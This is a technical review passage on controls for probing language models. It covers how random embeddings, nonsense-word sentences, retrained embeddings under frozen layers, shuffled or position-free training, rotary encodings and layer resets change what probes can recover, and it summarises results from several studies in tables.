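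OptiPrompt scores 16.6 points on the fully random model, but 15.9 of those come from giving the most common answer in the training data. With random embeddings and trained layers, it scores 20.3 points, 16.0 of them from the same strategy. The trained layers thus raise the rest of the score from 0.7 points to 4.3.

Some of this increase comes from relations where the answer often appears in the subject's name, as in "Governor of Tasmania", which applies to Tasmania. On that relation OptiPrompt scores 42.8% with trained layers and 9.6% with random ones. On capitals, where the test includes Sarajevo as the capital of Sarajevo Canton, it scores 11.8% and 0.0%. The trained layers may be copying the answer from the name. If trained attention carries the vector for "Tasmania" to the blank, BERT will answer "Tasmania" whatever that vector is, because the input and output share one embedding table.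 Zhong and colleagues did not test this, and copying can't explain every case. On "member of", where a name containing "football" typically goes with FIFA, OptiPrompt scores 45.8% with trained layers and 2.2% with random ones. The trained layers must at least bring information about the name to the blank.

Pretraining the whole model adds 32.0 points to OptiPrompt's score on the fully random model. Pretrained layers with random embeddings add 3.7 points, or 12% of that. This doesn't mean that the layers store only 12% of BERT's facts, because they can look up Dante's birthplace only if they receive something they can recognize as Dante. Even if all of BERT's knowledge of birthplaces were in its layers, random embeddings would make most of it unreachable. Zhong and colleagues used this control only to estimate what a prompt can learn from its training facts.

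### Easy facts and hard facts

They then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training data gets it right: the word-counting classifier, BERT trained further after its token embeddings were reset, or BERT trained further after all its weights were reset. The table also includes LPAQA, a method that chooses among paraphrased and automatically collected prompts.

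| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt's lead over handwritten prompts is about four times as large on the easy facts (34.1 points) as on the hard ones (8.7). Much of its apparent success at retrieving facts from BERT could therefore come from the training data. Its 6.3-point lead over AutoPrompt on the hard facts is better evidence that it also retrieves more facts from BERT.

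Zhong and colleagues caution that the hard facts may still be predictable from the training data in some way that their three models missed. Conversely, a prompt that gets an easy fact right did not necessarily learn it from the training data. The handwritten prompts were not fitted to that data and still get 41.5% of the easy facts right, so BERT's own training must supply many of them. The split into easy and hard facts shows which facts a prompt could have learned from its data, but not how it arrived at any particular answer.

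The trained layers help modestly when the embeddings are random, and this also affects the division of facts. One of the three models keeps BERT's trained layers, so some facts may count as easy partly because of what those layers learned in pretraining. On the relation "named after", a model with BERT's layers and new random embeddings gets 50.8% of the facts right after further training, compared with 1.6% when the layers are random too. A stricter measure of what can be learned from the training facts would leave out the pretrained layers.

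### Models that start from random embeddings

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, also compared pretrained with random embeddings, but as starting points for training. They trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some encoders started with pretrained GloVe embeddings and others with random ones, and training updated the embeddings in both cases. Probes then predicted three properties from the trained encoders' sentence vectors, each with a 50% chance baseline: the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural.

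The simplest encoder adds up the embeddings of the words. The others run an LSTM in both directions and average its outputs, take the largest value in each dimension, or keep the last output. Each table cell gives probe accuracy with pretrained starting embeddings, then with random ones.

| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of embeddings | 83.7 → 60.1 | 76.9 → 67.0 | 75.4 → 64.7 |
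| LSTM, average | 82.5 → 61.4 | 76.5 → 67.7 | 72.3 → 63.9 |
| LSTM, maximum | 78.3 → 62.9 | 74.0 → 69.5 | 68.5 → 62.8 |
| LSTM, last output | 74.6 → 63.0 | 71.8 → 67.5 | 69.3 → 61.3 |

Probe accuracy drops in all twelve comparisons, by 4 to 24 points, while accuracy on the inference task drops by only 5 to 7. For tense, the sum of embeddings scores highest with GloVe and loses the most without it. That encoder has no contextual layers, so nearly all of its tense information must have come from the embeddings. The LSTMs used the same embeddings but preserved somewhat less of that information.

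The drop is probably large because the words that reveal the answer differ between the probe's training and test sentences. The probe can't memorize these words, so it has to rely on similarities between word vectors. Embeddings that start from random values get those similarities only from the inference task.

The probe accuracy that remains above 50% also does not depend on whether the task requires the property. Ravichander and colleagues trained one set of models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, where tense cannot help predict the answer, and another on an equally large sample of all pairs. With random starting embeddings, the sum-of-embeddings encoder scored 61.4% on the tense probe in the first case and 61.3% in the second.

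The layers and embeddings of these models adapted to each other from the first step, which avoids the mismatch that complicates RTT. Because every part of every model had learned something before it was probed, the drop in the table measures the value of a head start for the embeddings. It doesn't show how pretrained layers would perform without their embeddings. It does show that a fully trained model's probe score may depend more on the training of its word vectors than on the task it was built for.

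### Taking away the meaning of the words

A milder way to remove lexical knowledge is to leave the model intact and change the sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in English web text with invented words that look English and fit the same grammatical slot. A plural noun became an invented plural noun, so the correct dependency tree stayed the same. They call these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. They trained probes for the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa on ordinary sentences and tested them on both kinds.

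The experiment used two probes, each scored differently. A probe built like a standard parser lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences across the three models, though BERT still beat the strongest simple baseline by 20.4 points. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe was scored by the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances between words in the tree. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that always predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

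This method largely avoids the input mismatch. The models split an invented word into familiar pieces, each with its trained embedding, so the layers still receive the kind of vectors they were trained on. The method also removes much less information than random embeddings do, only the meanings of many content words. Endings such as the plural "-s" and words like "the" and "of" remain, and their embeddings carry grammatical information.

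Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's result supports the claim that part of a probe's good score on trees comes from the meanings of words. They do not conclude that the models encode less syntax than people thought. They reused probes fitted to ordinary text, and such a probe may fail on nonsense sentences because it learned to rely on meaning, even where the tree is still recoverable from the vectors. Training new probes on nonsense sentences would test this, but they did not have enough invented words.

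### New embeddings under frozen layers

Another way around the mismatch is to freeze the pretrained layers and retrain the embeddings to fit them. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, did something close to this with four small decoder models that they trained on Wikipedia text. The task was to find who did what to whom. For example, given a sentence about a dog taking a walk and the question "Who took a walk?", the model has to mark "the dog". They froze the layers and trained a linear output on top, along with the token embeddings, which started from their pretrained values. The baseline was an untrained model of the same size, with its random layers frozen and its embeddings and output trained in the same way.

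A stricter version froze every embedding except the one for the token separating the question from the sentence. Scores are F1, based on the overlap between the marked words and the right answer.

| Parameters in the layers | Pretrained, embeddings retrained | Untrained, embeddings retrained | Pretrained, embeddings frozen | Untrained, embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 36.4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
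| 3.2 million | 39.6 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| 18.9 million | 43.6 | 25.5 | 30.5 | 27.8 |
| 56.7 million | 44.7 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 28.0 |

Pretraining the layers adds 12 to 19 points when the embeddings are retrained. When the embeddings are frozen, it adds 2.7 and 3.6 points at the two larger sizes, and the difference at the two smaller sizes is within the noise. In the largest model, retraining the embeddings raises the pretrained version by 13 points and lowers the untrained one by about 2. The pretrained layers have learned computations that are useful for the task, but most of the benefit appears only once the embeddings have adapted to them. Retraining the embeddings does not make up for random layers here, whereas it was enough for perfect scores on the algorithmic tasks of Zhong and Andreas.

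The layers don't account for all of the 12 to 19 points. Griffiths and Musolesi describe the baseline as a randomly initialized model, so its embeddings presumably started from random values too, while the pretrained model's embeddings started from pretrained values. Separating the two effects would require pretrained layers with embeddings that are reset to random values and then trained.

Work on moving a model from one language to another comes closer to that design. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on one language, froze its layers and continued training on English. They tested whether the model had learned that a verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun, as in "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". Only the text in the first language contained sentences that distinguish these two rules, so a preference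 for the right rule in English had to come from the first stage. They measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing gets 50%.

When both stages used English, the informative sentences raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5%. The gain was 1.7 points from German, 1.0 from Russian and 0.5 from Japanese. Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave English different token numbers in the second stage, so no word kept its embedding from the first stage. Transfer clearly failed, even though the language was the same and the frozen layers had already been trained on the informative sentences.

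Relearned embeddings may therefore not reveal everything the layers hold. The English text in the second stage fits both rules equally well, so training on it doesn't push the new embeddings toward whatever part of the layers computes the correct one. The layers may still contain the rule even if the new embeddings fail to trigger it. The effect was also small to begin with, at 5.5 points in the best case. The test compares sentence probabilities instead of training a probe, so it gives little evidence about how much information a probe could recover.

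Engineers who give a model a new vocabulary usually avoid random starting values. According to *Semantic Aware Linear Transfer by Recycling Pre-trained Language Models for Cross-lingual Transfer* (2025), several methods build each new embedding from the old embeddings of words with similar meanings, and one of them, FOCUS, uses a weighted average. This reduces the mismatch because the new vectors resemble those that the layers adapted to. These methods would not work as a probing control, because they would carry over the lexical knowledge that the control is meant to remove.

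## How much of the accuracy depends on word position?

Position alone gives a moderate score on syntax, since linking each word to the next recovers 48.9% of the dependency edges in Hewitt and Manning's test set. Trained models score much higher, but part of their advantage may also depend on word position. Researchers measure that part by removing word order and seeing how far the probe's accuracy falls. They do this in four ways, each of which leaves some information in place.

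| Method | What it takes away | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a trained model's position vectors with zeros or random vectors | The position signal that the layers adapted to | Layers that expect the old vectors; with random vectors, also a distinct mark for each position |
| Shuffle the words of each sentence | The sentence's original order | The words, the trained position vectors, and layers trained on ordinary text |
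| Train a model without position encodings | The explicit position signal, from the start | The words of each sentence and, in some architectures, order that the attention step reveals |
| Train a model on shuffled text | Most of the order in the training text | Position vectors, and the true order of the sentences that the probe reads later |

In the three-character code, a model with zeroed position vectors is T0T and one with random position vectors is TRT. Both changes give the layers inputs that differ from those they were trained on, as random embeddings do. A model trained without position encodings is also T0T, but it avoids this mismatch because its layers never adapted to a position signal.

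### Replacing the position vectors of a trained model

In *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) tested multilingual BERT and the encoder of M-BART, a model whose pretraining includes restoring shuffled text. They ran each model with its own position vectors, with random ones, and with zeros in their place. They built syntactic trees from each model in two ways, without training a probe. The first treats the attention weights between words as the strengths of possible links and builds the tree with the largest total weight. The second does the same with the effect that hiding one word has on the model's prediction of another.

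Taktasheva and colleagues changed the word order of English, Swedish and Russian sentences by reordering a phrase ("He did not go school to yesterday"), moving a whole clause, or shuffling every word. They measured the effect with δUUAS, the UUAS of the tree from the intact sentence minus the UUAS of the tree from the changed one. With the original position vectors, δUUAS was close to zero for reordered phrases and clauses and larger for full shuffling. Replacing the position vectors with random or zero vectors changed these results only slightly, and they conclude that the models barely use position to build syntactic trees.

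A small δUUAS doesn't establish this conclusion, because it can also mean that the model has become insensitive to word order. Suppose the trees have a UUAS of 45% for the intact sentence and 40% for the changed one, a difference of 5 points. If zeroing the position vectors lowers both scores to 25%, the difference falls to zero although the trees are much worse. Zeroing should always remove the difference, because without position vectors BERT's attention gives two words the same weight wherever they stand, so both versions of a sentence should produce the same tree.

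Taktasheva and colleagues also compared the attention weights for the intact and the changed sentence. The distance between the two was significantly smaller when random or zeroed vectors replaced the original position vectors, so the original vectors must have been making attention more sensitive to word order. Taktasheva and colleagues instead count this result as further evidence that the models hardly rely on position.

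Absolute scores would show whether the trees got worse, but the paper's appendix gives only the lowest and highest UUAS for each model, language and type of change, without separating the three position settings. For multilingual BERT on English, the attention method scores between 20% and 38%, and the other method between 23% and 47%. These scores are all below the 48.9% that the chain of neighboring words gets on newspaper text, and the chain would probably do better on the shorter sentences used here. Removing position can't make trees this poor much worse.

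*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict which of an image's 196 patches a vector came from, with chance at 0.5%. In a model trained with supervision, the probe is 100% accurate at the first three of twelve blocks. Zeroing 20 features that carry position, just before the third block, reduces this to 21.5%, while zeroing 20 random features leaves it at 100%. The edit therefore removed most of the position information, and the loss isn't just a side effect of editing the vectors. With the position features zeroed, accuracy keeps falling to 3.2% at the last block, but position also fades in the intact model, where the probe gets only 8.1% at that block.

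### Shuffling the words around the target

Acs and colleagues repeated their grammatical-feature tasks with the words around the target word shuffled. They both trained and tested the probe on shuffled sentences, so it could adapt to them. In other runs, they masked either the target or the two words on each side of it. The scores are averages over their 247 tasks, and the last column shows results for the letter-by-letter LSTM that learns only from the probe's data.

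| Input | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Letter LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact sentence | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| Two words masked on each side | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Context shuffled | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| Target word masked | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 |

Shuffling the words lowers probe accuracy by 5.8 points for mBERT and 5.7 for XLM-RoBERTa. Both still score about 4 points higher than a probe on their embedding layers, so their layers gather useful information from context even when the words are out of order. The English word "yesterday", for example, suggests the past tense wherever it appears in a sentence.

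Shuffling lowers accuracy more than masking the four nearest words, even though it removes no words. A shuffled sentence still contains the helpful word, but the layers may no longer be able to link it to the right word. The scrambled input is also unlike anything in pretraining, and the layers may handle it badly for that reason alone. The letter LSTM avoids this problem because it is trained on shuffled sentences from the start, and it loses only 1.6 points. But it also depends less on context than mBERT does, so its loss doesn't show how much mBERT would lose without the problem of unfamiliar input.

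The effect of shuffling words varies widely between languages and tasks. Shuffling has little or no effect on tasks about verbs, which mostly mark tense and number in their own endings. Scores also barely change for Uralic languages such as Finnish, which mark case with endings on the noun. Accuracy falls most in the Indic languages, Hindi and Urdu, where nouns take one of their cases only before a postposition, a word that works like an English preposition but follows its noun. On Indic case tasks, masking the next two words reduces accuracy by over 20%, while masking the previous two has almost no effect. How much a probe depends on position is therefore partly determined by the language, and the dependence is strongest where a particular neighboring word contains the answer.

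The models with random layers, which make little use of context, lose less than 1 point whether or not their embeddings are trained. mBERT's 5.8-point loss therefore comes from how its trained layers use word order, not from position alone.

### Position in the model's own predictions

*Reconstruction Probing* (Kim, Khilnani and colleagues, 2022) replaced the trained probe with the prediction head that BERT-style models already use to fill in masked words. It measured how much the vector of one word helps the model guess the other words of the sentence, on 10,000 English sentences with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

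One experiment first runs the model on the whole sentence "Buddy chased Cookie" and saves the vector for "Buddy" at every layer. It then gives the model "Buddy" followed by two blanks and inserts the saved vectors at the same layers. The blanks can draw only on those vectors, so if the model gives "chased" a higher probability as the second word, the vectors must contain information about it. Five input conditions separate the possible sources of the increase.

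| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full context | Blanks, position vectors, and the saved vectors for "Buddy" |
| Embedding with position | Blanks, position vectors, and the input embedding of "Buddy" |
| Embedding without position | Blanks and the input embedding of "Buddy" |
| Blanks with position | Blanks and position vectors |
| Blanks without position | Blanks only |

To compare two conditions, Kim and colleagues use the log odds ratio. If the correct word has probability *p* in the richer condition and *q* in the poorer one, then

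LOR = ln[ (*p*/(1−*p*)) / (*q*/(1−*q*)) ].

A rise in accuracy from 1% to 20% gives a log odds ratio of ln(0.25/0.0101), or about 3.2, and a value of zero means the extra information didn't help. Log odds ratios between successive conditions add up, so the total gain from blanks without position to full context is the sum of the gains from adding position vectors, adding the embedding of "Buddy", and replacing that embedding with the saved vectors.

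The full context helps the model guess words close to "Buddy", both in the sentence and in its dependency tree. Most of that gain is already present at the input layer. Judging by the scales of the paper's charts for BERT, position vectors raise the log odds by up to about 10, the embedding adds at most about 2, and the saved vectors add around 0.1. For RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the saved vectors are generally no better than the plain embedding and often worse. They do worst when two words form a common phrase, such as "according to", because the embedding of one word is enough to predict the other.

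Kim and colleagues think the result is probably a quirk of the method, which gives the models sentences made almost entirely of blanks and moves vectors from one run into another, neither of which happens in training. They reject the explanation that context harms these models, because many other studies show that contextual vectors are more useful than embeddings.

The same caution applies to BERT's large gain from position vectors. BERT also never received a row of blanks without position vectors in training, and it may give real words very low probabilities on such an input. Adding the position vectors could help mainly by giving BERT an input it can process. In DistilBERT, position vectors alone slightly lower the odds of the correct word. The experiment is good evidence that the input layer determines much of what these models predict in this setting, but it doesn't measure how much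 a tense or syntax probe depends on position.

### Training a model without word order

If a model trains on text without word order from the start, its layers can't come to depend on word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on several versions of the same 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In one version, they shuffled the words of each sentence so that none stayed in its original place. In another, they drew words at random according to their overall frequency, so the words in a sentence were unrelated. They then tested all the models on ordinary text.

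The first two rows of the table are for a probe with hidden layers that predicts which word each word depends on. Its score, UAS, is like UUAS but also requires the direction of the link to be correct. The next four rows are for probes that read a vector for the whole sentence. The last two rows use no trained probe and show how often the model gives the grammatical word a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

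| Test | Ordinary text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency links, web text | 80.4 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Dependency links, newspaper text | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Number of the subject | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Number of the object | 75.9 | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| Whether two neighboring words have swapped places | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
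| Verb agreement across an intervening noun | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

Probes for tense and number lose almost no accuracy when the model is trained on shuffled text, and the object-number probe even improves. Many English words mark these features in their endings, and a model can learn which words belong together without learning their order. Accuracy on dependency links drops by 8 to 11 points, a modest loss for a property that seems to depend on order.

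Pretraining may contribute little to a dependency score. The model in the random-words column never saw a meaningful sentence in training, yet its probe scores 74.2 on web text and 80.1 on newspaper text. Allowing for variation between training runs, it does no worse than the probe on the model trained on shuffled sentences. The probe itself is trained on annotated sentences in normal order, 12,543 for web text and 39,832 for newspaper text, and the model's position vectors give it each word's place in the sentence. From these it can learn how English words usually attach to their neighbors.

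Tests without a probe don't allow this learning, and training on shuffled sentences lowers accuracy on them far more. Accuracy on verb agreement falls by 32 points. Part of the fall may be because normal sentences are unfamiliar to a model trained on shuffled ones, but the model scores barely above the 50% expected by chance. A model can therefore do nearly as well as RoBERTa on some trained probes without learning to use word order in its own predictions.

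Sinha and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa on ordinary text without position vectors. After further training on a paraphrase task that uses sentence pairs with swapped words, this model reached 57.2% accuracy, about the same as a randomly initialized model (56.6%). Models with position vectors reached 89.7% when pretrained on shuffled sentences and 94.5% when pretrained on ordinary text. Position vectors evidently help even when a model learns them from shuffled text.

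In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason by fitting linear probes to the same models' top-layer vectors for ordinary sentences. One probe predicted which of two words came first, and the other predicted a word's position in the sentence. The position probe's training and test data shared no words, so it couldn't rely on memorizing where particular words usually appear.

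| Model | Which word came first (10,000 training examples) | Variation in position explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 80.4% | 68% |
| Shuffled sentences | 71.8% | 60% |
| No position vectors | 50.2% | 3% |

Ravishankar and colleagues take this to show that models trained on shuffled text still hold substantial information about natural word order. The probes support a weaker claim, because they only test whether a word's position in the input sentence can be recovered from its vector. RoBERTa adds position information to every word at the input, whatever text it was trained on. Even random position vectors might be enough for the probes to succeed, as long as each position has its own. The no-position row confirms that the position vectors are the source of the position information.

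Their explanation of how the shuffled models learned anything about order is more convincing. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step. The pieces of a word therefore stayed together and in order, and the model could learn from them what it means for two positions to be adjacent. Short sentences also gave the models some information about order. No word was allowed to keep its place, so "I read books" could only become "read books I" or "books I read", and each keeps one original pair of neighbors.

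Sentence length provides a third clue. Some words are typical of short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", so late positions tend to contain different words from early ones. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training two small models on randomly drawn words. The position vectors developed no structure when word frequencies were the same at every sentence length, but nearby positions came to have similar vectors when short and long sentences used different words.

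The attention patterns also suggest that the shuffled model learned something about adjacency. Even in its first layer, it tends to attend to neighboring words, while the model without position vectors spreads its attention more evenly. This matters most for short dependencies. A probe on the shuffled model does nearly as well as one on the ordinary model when the dependency is between adjacent words, but does worse on longer dependencies. The gap between the model without position vectors and the ordinary model grows almost steadily with distance. Because most dependencies in English are short, an average over all of them hides much of what shuffled training removes.

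Ravishankar and colleagues also changed position vectors after pretraining. Adding random position vectors to the model trained without them, and then training it further on five language tasks, brought no real improvement. Replacing the ordinary model's position vectors with ones based on fixed sine waves made its results significantly worse. The layers had adapted to their original position vectors, so a drop after a swap is as hard to interpret as a low score for a random-embedding model.

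### Rotary encodings and causal masks

Most of these experiments treat position as a vector that can be replaced. Many current models have no such vector. They use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts only inside the attention step. Before attention multiplies one token's query *q* by another's key *k*, RoPE rotates both by angles proportional to the positions of their tokens. If *R*(*m*) is the rotation for position *m*, then

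*R*(*m*)*q* · *R*(*n*)*k* = *q* · *R*(*n*−*m*)*k*.

With rotary position embeddings, position affects the attention score between two tokens only through their distance, *n*−*m*. No position vector *p* is added to the residual stream. An experimenter can still switch the rotation off or scramble its angles, but this changes every attention layer at once.

Unlike BERT, current language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains how a causal model keeps some access to word order even without position encodings. Attention weights sum to 1, so if each token gives equal weight to everything it can attend to, the second token gives the first a weight of 1/2, the third gives it 1/3 and the tenth 1/10. The first token's share of a vector therefore indicates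 the vector's position in the text. Neighboring tokens also average over nearly the same earlier tokens, which makes their vectors similar.

According to *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022), Haviv and colleagues trained models without position encodings and found that probes on their middle layers could still predict each token's absolute position. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that masked models like BERT, by contrast, lose all position information when their position vectors are removed. The causal mask isn't a complete substitute for an encoding, though. In the experiments of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with sine-wave or rotary encodings could learn to favor either end of a sequence, while models with the mask alone could learn to favor only the beginning.

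In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) switched off both sources in trained models. They first predicted each head's attention scores from the distance between tokens, then measured how much adding the tokens' absolute positions improved the prediction. With a pure rotary encoding, only distance should matter. The table gives the extra share of variation that absolute position explains, averaged over attention heads.

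| Model | Unchanged | Rotation switched off | Rotation angles scrambled | Causal mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.43% | 4.13% | 3.88% | 0.51% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.53% | 4.96% | 3.70% | 0.14% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.82% | 3.91% | 3.86% | 0.22% |

Switching off the rotary position encoding (RoPE) in a trained decoder makes attention depend two to three times as much on absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues explain that the tokens' vectors already contain position information from other sources, which the rotation partly hides from attention. A probing experiment therefore can't remove all position information from a trained decoder just by removing RoPE.

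Removing the causal mask reduces the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size, so the mask is the largest source in all three models. This division is approximate because it assumes that the two sources add up, and because the models were trained with the mask in place.

The averages are small, but nearly all of the effect is at the start of the text. Absolute position explains an extra 25% to 31% of the variation for the first five tokens, but only about 3% by the thirteenth. Probing data sets consist mostly of single sentences, which fall largely in this early range if the model reads them one at a time.

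Part of the effect that remains without the mask comes from the first token. Llama and Mistral start every text with the same special token. In normal use it can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same for every text, and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference point. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced this token's embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random vocabulary item, the effect remaining without the mask fell by 40% for the first five tokens. A version of such a model with random embeddings would therefore lose some position information along with its knowledge of words, unless the experimenter kept the start token's embedding.

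Researchers found no single place in the model where they could remove position information. Removing the direction in the vectors that best predicts a token's position reduced the effect by only 3% in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Switching off the 52 attention heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

These measurements concern attention, and no study appears to report how accuracy on grammar changes after randomizing a current model's rotary encoding and fitting new probes. Training separate models with and without the encoding would avoid the mismatch. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) does this for a different property. Its models read lists of 20 objects in lettered boxes, and a new linear probe for each model predicts a box's place in the list. A second probe predicts which object is in the box, which doesn't depend on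 list order because the objects change places from prompt to prompt. An equivalent grammar study would train two probes on each model, one for syntax and one for a property that word order doesn't affect.

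## Which layers hold the learned contribution?

Comparing a trained model with a random-layer model gives a single figure for how much the learned weights of all the contextual layers add to probe accuracy. To find which layers hold that contribution, an experimenter can reset some layers and keep the rest trained. For example, if a probe reads the vectors after layer 8 of a 12-layer BERT, the experimenter can reset some of the first eight layers.

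| Design | Example | What the layer-8 probe measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reset one layer | Layer 5 | The loss from removing layer 5's learned weights while its neighbors stay trained |
| Reset every layer from some depth upward | Layers 5 to 12 | How much four trained layers supply when random ones follow |
| Reset every layer up to some depth | Layers 1 to 5 | What layers 6 to 8 can do with input from random layers |

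Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, call the single-layer design layerwise randomization and the cumulative design cascading randomization. They used both to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence an image classifier's decision.

The vector after layer 8 depends only on the input and on layers 1 to 8, so resetting layers 9 to 12 can't change the score of a probe that reads it. The second design therefore gives the same result whether the experimenter resets layers 5 to 12 or only 5 to 8. This doesn't hold for a probe that reads a weighted sum of all the layers, as in the experiments of Tenney and colleagues and of Acs and colleagues, because every reset layer affects what that probe reads.

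The designs also differ in how easy they are to interpret. When layers 5 and up are reset, layers 1 to 4 still receive their usual input, and the random layers never had one. The third design has the same input mismatch as a random-embedding model, and resetting only layer 5 causes a milder version of it in layers 6 to 8.

### Resetting one layer of an image classifier

The best-known experiments of this kind used image models. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset one layer of a trained network at a time and tested the network without further training. They either re-initialized the layer, restoring a saved copy of its weights from the start of training, or re-randomized it, drawing new weights from the distribution used for initialization. In the 2022 journal version, Zhang and colleagues call a layer "robust" if the reset does little harm and "critical"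 if accuracy falls to about the level of guessing.

Their simplest network had three fully connected layers of 256 units and learned to recognize handwritten digits. Re-randomizing any layer reduced the network to guessing. Re-initializing a layer, which restores its starting weights, was harmful only for the first layer and had little effect for the later ones. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether the layer was critical. The later layers were more robust in wider networks, though this trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs.

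The two resets probably have different effects because of the layers that follow. If training did not change a layer much in ways that matter, the next layer adapted to its particular random values. Drawing new random values rearranges the vectors, so the next layer computes with the wrong numbers. As in the earlier example of rotated vectors, a newly fitted probe might still do well on a re-randomized layer, even when re-randomizing it ruins the network.

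Results were different for ResNets, image networks built from blocks with residual connections. The blocks come in stages, and the first block of each stage changes the size of its input, so its connection can't pass the input on unchanged. The table gives error rates in percent. The second column is the average error after re-initializing one block at a time, for all blocks except the first in each stage. The last two columns give the error when Zhang and colleagues froze all of those blocks at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network, and when they left the blocks out entirely.

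| Network and data | Intact | One block re-initialized | Blocks frozen at random values | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Re-initializing one block of the larger network lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet, a data set with many more classes, while training without any learning in those blocks lowers it by 4.0. The sum of small single-layer losses is therefore a poor guide to what the layers contribute together. Zhang and colleagues found the same in trained networks. When they reset all the individually robust layers at once, the networks performed poorly, but by choosing carefully they could reset about half of the layers together.

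All of these experiments measure the network's error on its own task without refitting the final classifier, which shows whether the rest of the network can still work after the reset. A probe score would show whether a property is still recoverable from the vectors. A reset can raise the task error while leaving the property recoverable, or make the property unrecoverable without raising the task error.

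Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, asked whether the critical layers depend on the training method. They took fifty ResNet-50 models with the same architecture and training images but different training procedures, and randomized individual layers inside the blocks. For each of 10,000 images, they measured the angle between the lists of output probabilities before and after a layer was randomized. This measure also captures cases where accuracy stays the same but the network makes different mistakes. Criticality is near 0% when randomizing the layer hardly changes the output and near 100% when it changes the output almost completely.

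The first convolution and the final classifier were critical in all fifty models, and no layer was dispensable in all of them. For example, one convolution layer in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which alters the training images. Training on images altered to fool the network raised criticality, mostly in the first two of the four stages, and stronger alterations raised it further. Models whose training began without labels, using DINO, MoCo v3 or SwAV, had many dispensable layers in the last three stages, and models trained with some newer recipes had many in the deeper layers.

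Two models with the same architecture can therefore have their learned contribution in different layers. A map of the important layers in one language model may not apply to another trained differently, though Gavrikov and colleagues tested only image models. Their measurements also varied considerably with the random draw, with a standard error of up to 45% for a few layers.

### What passes through a reset layer

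Resetting one layer often does little because of the residual connection around it. If *g*_j is the function that layer *j* computes with random weights, the vector after the reset layer is

*h*′_j = *h*_{j−1} + *g*_j(*h*_{j−1}).

The input *h*_{j−1} is intact, but *g*_j(*h*_{j−1}), a term unrelated to the property, has replaced the learned term *f*_j(*h*_{j−1}). A linear probe with weights *w* now computes *w·h*_{j−1} plus the noise *w·g*_j(*h*_{j−1}).

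Suppose the vectors for "read" lie at +1 along the probe's direction in the past tense and at −1 in the present, and the noise from one reset layer has a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe makes a mistake when the noise pushes a vector past zero, which is two standard deviations away, so this happens about 2% of the time. If four layers are reset and their noise is independent, the standard deviation doubles to 1 and the error rate rises to 16%. With twelve layers, the error rate is 28%. This accumulation of noise may explain why random layers scored below the embeddings they received in Acs and colleagues' experiment.

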